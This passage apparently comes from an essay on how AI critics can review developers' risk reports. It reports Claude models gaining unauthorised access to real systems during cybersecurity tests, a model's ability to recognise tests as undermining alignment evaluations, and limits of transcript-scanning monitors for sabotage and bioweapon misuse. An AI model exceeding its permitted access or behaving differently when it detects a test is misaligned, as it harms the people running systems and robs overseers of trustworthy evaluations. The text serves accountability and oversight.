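Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, used public information to challenge Anthropic's safety claims. He objected that ruling out eight listed routes to disaster doesn't rule out unlisted ones, and that a model able to recognise tests could undermine the tests of its alignment. He also disputed the claim that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour, pointing out that Anthropic's models had gained unintended internet access during cybersecurity tests without the company noticing at the time. But he found several claims hard to evaluate as an outsider, especially those about Anthropic's training processes.

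A language model could raise most of the same objections, because they concern steps in the argument or facts that are already public. But it couldn't tell whether the examples in the text are typical of those the company left out. Suppose a report describes nine attempts at sabotage, all of which the monitoring caught. A critic can ask how many the monitoring missed, but that question applies to any such report, and even a more capable critic couldn't answer it from the text. Jurkovic and colleagues could say something specific about the monitoring because they had read the examples the company left out.

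### Claude's review of the report

Anthropic has tried giving an AI critic that kind of access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company let an instance of Claude Mythos 5 read internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published it in the report.

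Claude first acknowledged that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also wrote that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. It objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment when it could have published a less detailed version.

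A reader of only the public text could hardly have made the last two criticisms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report anyway, writing that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

At least one public statement says that AI helped criticise such a report, but there is less evidence about whether AI helped write one. The Next Web describes Claude reviewing the report and searching transcripts for it, but doesn't mention Claude drafting any of it. The scope statement in METR's October review lists the material its reviewers relied on, but doesn't say whether they used a model.

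### How a published critique can mislead

When a report includes a critique of itself, readers can easily overestimate how rigorously it was tested. Anthropic asked Claude whether the draft was faithful to what the company knew. A faithful report can still be wrong about the risk if the company never ran the test that would have revealed a problem, so "largely faithful" is not a second opinion that the risk is low. Mowshowitz notes that when the report came out, the trust that can request an external review of it had not done so.

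A critic can also search carefully and still miss relevant material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used an AI agent to find tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while assembling files for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the agent had missed, and they contained a fourth incident. People who had read in July about such a large scan might reasonably have thought there were only three incidents.

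Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the process found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but four known cases are too few to show that the search misses very little. A search that detects only 40% of incidents would still find all four about once in 40 attempts.

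The report's search for biological misuse raises a similar problem. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against bioweapon requests did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors. Claude Sonnet 5 scanned the contractors' messages and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. The Next Web reports that staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

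Reading flagged transcripts shows how many alarms were false, but not how many dangerous exchanges the model missed. Even reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would reveal little. If staff read 3,000 and found them all harmless, the rate of dangerous exchanges could be as high as 0.1%, or 133,000 out of 133 million. A better test would be to plant messages that experts know to be dangerous and count how many Claude flags.

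A developer could also mislead readers by choosing which critique to publish. Suppose a critic raises a serious objection in 70% of runs. If the developer runs it five times and the runs are independent, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one run raises no serious objection, and the developer could publish only that one. Runs of one model often agree, which lowers the chance, but the developer can raise it again by changing the prompt between runs. Developers may do this in good faith. Someone who believes the system is safe may blame a harsh critique on a badly worded prompt and rewrite the prompt, which would introduce confirmation bias into a process meant to correct it.

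### A record that outsiders can check

Outsiders can detect most of these problems if the developer keeps a full log of the review:

| What to keep | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| The model's version and settings, and the prompt and output of every run | Whether the developer published an unusually mild critique |
| A list of the files the critic could open | Whether it could have found the problem |
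| Every objection in its original wording | Whether a summary softened it |
| Who rejected each objection, and why | Whether the reason is true |
| The evidence or change that answered each accepted objection | Whether it deals with the objection |
| The critic's results on planted flaws | How much it means when the critic finds nothing |

The rejected objections may be the most useful part of the log. For example, a critic of the drug-dose system might write, "No test question involves a patient with failing kidneys", and an engineer might reject this because the system is only for general wards. An outsider who reads the log could then ask how many patients on those wards have kidney disease, and might find that the engineer was wrong. If the report listed only accepted objections, nobody outside the company would know that the objection had been raised.

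The log should include the original outputs as well as the prompts, because a developer may withdraw the model, and rerunning a prompt may give a different answer. Recording the prompt and the planned number of runs before starting also makes any later change visible. Liu and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues similarly registered their hypotheses publicly before their experiments.

A developer may have good reasons not to publish a log that describes security weaknesses or unreleased research, but it can still show the whole log to a reviewer who is free to report on it. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to METR and an internal stress-testing team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. In its November assessment, METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. When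 Anthropic planned changes to an earlier report, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix explaining the differences. A reviewer with the full log of an AI critique could likewise publish how many objections the developer rejected and how many of those rejections were mistakes, without revealing the objections.
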